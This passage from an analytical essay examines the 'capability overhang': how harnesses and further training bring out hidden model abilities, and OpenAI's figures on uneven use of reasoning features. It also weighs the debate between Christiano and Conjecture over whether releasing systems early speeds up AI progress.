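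Spending far more on each answer might also bring out abilities early. One participant guessed that this could preview the models of 6 to 12 months later, but would cost too much to be practical for most uses. Another objected that nobody knows whether people are spending that money in the best way, so disappointing returns from present methods don't prove that better ones would fail too.

Another participant pointed out that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems on a benchmark of software repairs with only a basic tool for running commands, and 74% with a more elaborate setup. The better setup removed about a fifth of the failures, a useful gain but far smaller than the one on ARC-AGI-3. The same participant said that METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work unaided, had gained much less from its own work on elicitation than OpenAI had from further training.

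METR (2024) tried several kinds of agent software with models ranging from an untuned GPT-4 to later releases. One published design, ReAct, performed very poorly until METR made it shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. A tester who skipped these routine fixes would have greatly underrated the models. METR also noted that strong published agents suited to its tasks were hard to find, since some rely on submitting several answers and getting feedback on each.

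On the other side, participants pointed to experiments in which models ran a small shop or worked together on open-ended projects. The models made mistakes that people saw much less often in programming products, on which companies had spent far more effort. Anthropic, which had let a model run a shop, thought better prompts and business tools could fix many of the model's errors. One participant who doubted that harnesses mattered much conceded that reasoning models had revealed an overhang, because they showed how much ability further training could bring out.

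A sceptic asked Alfour to name a useful task that current models could do in theory but that nobody had got them to do. Alfour listed better prompting, further training, better harnesses and better ways of choosing among answers. He added that in three years people would know much more about what to do with the models, even if the sceptic couldn't think of an example now. The sceptic replied that these were methods, not tasks. Alfour has a point, since no one can list undiscovered abilities, but he could make the same argument if there were none to discover.

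Another participant suggested that a better test was whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used them as well as possible. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided one case in which the way people ran a model made an enormous difference. But the settings that helped Sol were the ones OpenAI had trained it to work with. The reinforcement learning had worked, as the reply to Alfour would predict, and the official harness then hid much of its effect. Alfour's warning about tests still applies, because a safety tester using a generic harness could also miss much of what a model can do.

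### Seven times as much thinking

By January 2026 OpenAI was using "capability overhang" mainly for the use gap. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimated that gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working on a problem before it answers. Among subscribers to OpenAI's Plus plan, who all pay the same price and have automatic access to reasoning models, a "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of what the company calls "thinking capabilities" as the median user.

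Power users also got almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. If the same people rank highest on both measures, they sent a little over twice as many messages and asked for harder work in each. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens in total as the typical subscriber and more than five times as many per message, though many of them work on AI.

The comparison shows that some people use ChatGPT far more heavily than others with the same access, but not that the others are missing anything. OpenAI called its measure an imperfect proxy that doesn't show how much the tools could do. A short, correct answer to a clear question adds very little to the measure. More reasoning isn't always better either. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol did better with about a sixth of the output once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

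OpenAI also found a gap between countries. Those at the top used about three times as many reasoning tokens per Plus subscriber as those at the bottom, and the highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. But as OpenAI acknowledged, $20 a month is a larger share of income in a poorer country, so the people who pay it there may be unusually keen.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes several objections. OpenAI can't see how much a country uses other companies' models, and its figures don't show that heavier use makes anyone more productive. OpenAI had also treated it as a problem that 19% of active users on its plan for large companies had never tried data analysis, but some of them may have no data to analyse. The German outlet adds that OpenAI would profit from the heavier use it recommends.

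A survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies gave OpenAI some evidence that using AI tools helps. Workers who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits the tools would both use them more and save more time, so we can't tell from the survey what would happen if everyone else copied them.

### Why people may use so little of what they have

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blamed the way people work, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). He said that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as a simple search, or too big, such as a billion-dollar problem. On this view, workers both underestimate and overestimate the systems, and training workers better would help.

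In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans blamed the product. A stronger model may not help someone stuck in front of a chatbot's blank box, because a chatbot may be the wrong tool for what they need. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Willison quotes, had made a similar complaint in 2024. He thought language models were so general that developers had fooled themselves into believing they didn't need to find out what customers wanted.

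As evidence, Evans used OpenAI's figure that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. He then said these people used ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but the figure doesn't show that. Someone who sent 19 messages every week would still fall below 1,000, and so would someone who joined in October and sent ten a day until New Year. Many people do use ChatGPT lightly, but probably more often than he suggests.

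But a badly designed product can also hide what a model can do. Someone who would happily have a model check their tax return, but never thinks to ask, is still part of the use gap. The designer may be at fault, and OpenAI and Evans could both be right about that person. They disagree about people who know what the model offers and don't want it.

Unreliable answers give people another good reason to hold back. Suppose a task takes $h$ minutes by hand and checking the model's answer takes $c$ minutes. With probability $q$ the answer is wrong, and the person then does the whole task by hand. Using the model saves time on average only if

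$$c+qh<h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c}{h}<1-q.$$

OpenAI cites its own test in which the best models matched industry experts on about 70% of professional tasks. If the other 30% of answers were useless, a model would save time only when checking an answer takes less than 70% of the time needed to do the task. That is easy for a routine email, but may be impossible for a list of legal cases if the lawyer has to find and read every case to confirm it exists. This calculation ignores the value of answers that fall short of an expert's but are still useful, and it also leaves out the mistakes the lawyer fails to catch.

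In a 2025 essay that Willison quotes, Evans asked where generative AI's error rate might be "a feature, not a bug". Brainstorming is one plausible answer, since a bad idea takes only a second to reject. Someone who uses a chatbot for brainstorming but not for their accounts may be judging it correctly. The fifth premise is therefore much better supported for people who rely on scores from a poor harness than for people who use ChatGPT less than OpenAI would like.

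### The case for early release

Sam Altman made the best-known case for early release in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay. He argued that people learn what AI can do by using it, that a gradual transition gives society time to adapt, and that several small changes are safer than one large one.

The first of these claims is sound, though limited. If an ability or fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, and 50 testers hold 200 conversations each, the chance that any of them sees it is $1-(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or about 10%. In a million conversations, it is almost certain to appear. OpenAI says it was shocked by the creative uses people found for ChatGPT, and that finding new uses takes a community of people exploring the tools.

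The same search also turns up harmful uses, and the people who find them may not tell anyone. Jack Clark, quoted in Willison (2023), wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang and that nobody knew the full range of its plausible misuses either. A company that runs the model on its own computers can respond to misuse by changing the product or closing accounts. It can't do that with a model people have downloaded, and Davidson and colleagues warn that many people could afford to strengthen such a model in ways its maker never expected.

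How much time society gains depends on whether the release also brings the next system closer. Say that a more dangerous system would arrive $D$ months after the present one. If a company releases the present one $a$ months earlier, and the excitement brings the dangerous one forward by $b$ months, society has

$$D+a-b$$

months between the two. With $D=36$, $a=6$ and $b=4$, people get 38 months of warning instead of 36. Researchers who are trying to make the dangerous system safe have four months less, however, because they didn't need the release to start work. Early release can thus help one group prepare while it hurts another, and if $b$ is larger than $a$ it hurts both.

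Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, made a more exact version of the argument about smaller surprises. He wrote that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". He also expected that slower investment now would leave room for faster investment later, and estimated that these two effects would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

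### Does closing an overhang speed everything up?

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) responded to Christiano two and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. The company, where Alfour worked, argued that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new abilities. It said that once a method is public, other laboratories train their next models to use it, and impressive results attract money. It added that nobody can predict which combination of model and method will be dangerous, so each advance carries a risk. People can already gain money and prestige by speeding up progress, so Conjecture wanted an overwhelming case for doing so before anyone worried about AI joined in.

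Conjecture also claimed that a small push now has large effects later because progress compounds. Under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that this is a mistake if progress is exponential. Let ability grow as $C(t)=C_0e^{kt}$, so that it reaches a dangerous level $L$ at time

$$T=\frac{\ln(L/C_0)}{k}.$$

If ability grows exponentially at rate $k$, a discovery that multiplies it by $m$ brings the dangerous level forward by $\frac{\ln m}{k}$, whether the discovery comes early or late. When ability doubles every year, a 10% improvement brings the date forward by about 50 days, which is the time everyone else would have needed to make the same improvement. In Conjecture's graph, the supposedly small push shortens the remaining time by a third to a half, which would take an enormous discovery.

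Another participant pointed out that the claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose ability $C$ follows $\frac{dC}{dt}=kC^2$. The time left before it becomes infinite is then $\frac{1}{kC}$, and a 10% improvement in ability removes one eleventh of that time. This is about 11 months with ten years to go, but about one month with one year to go, so an early push would matter more. No one in the discussion claimed to know which kind of growth describes AI.

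Conjecture replied that its graph was only an illustration. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. The commenter objected that dollars don't measure ability, and asked why the same discovery would be worth as much today as in ten years.

The second participant also said that closing an overhang is clearly good when someone will almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early doesn't speed up what comes afterwards. The ideal case would be a button that produces half of all the remaining progress at once, then stops research until the world would have got that far anyway. People would see the abilities years early, and nothing later would come any sooner. At the other extreme, an overhang might be the only thing preventing a dangerous system, in which case closing it would be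 a disaster.

ChatGPT seems to meet the first condition but not the second. Several companies had similar chatbots, so one of them would probably have released a good one before long. But the launch alarmed Google, and spending on AI has since grown enormously. Jones put the spending of three large companies in 2020 at roughly $100 billion a year, including research. Evans puts the big four cloud companies' spending on infrastructure alone at about $400 billion in 2025, with plans for at least $650 billion in 2026. Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano's point that early spending may slow later growth could still prove right, though growth has not slowed in the nearly four years since the launch.

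The commenter from DeepMind answered that nobody in the debate thought faster progress was good in itself. The question was whether a smaller overhang is worth the lost time, and Conjecture had mostly asserted that it isn't. The second participant eventually settled on a weaker position, that the time lost by closing an overhang usually outweighs the benefit and that anyone who proposes closing one should have to make a strong case.

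Specifying which gap a release would close resolves part of the disagreement. Conjecture's claim that closing an overhang is the same as advancing AI fits the elicitation gap very well, since a new way to bring out an ability is as useful to a rival laboratory as to a safety tester. The claim fits the use gap less well, because teaching a doctor to use an existing feature gives other laboratories no new method, although the subscription fee may help pay for the next model.

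Alfour thinks safety testers face a dilemma even though they don't have to release anything to the public. If they elicit a model's abilities badly, they give people false confidence, and if they do it well and publish, they help companies build stronger systems. They could tell governments what a model did and keep the method secret, though news of a striking result might still encourage competitors to look for the method.
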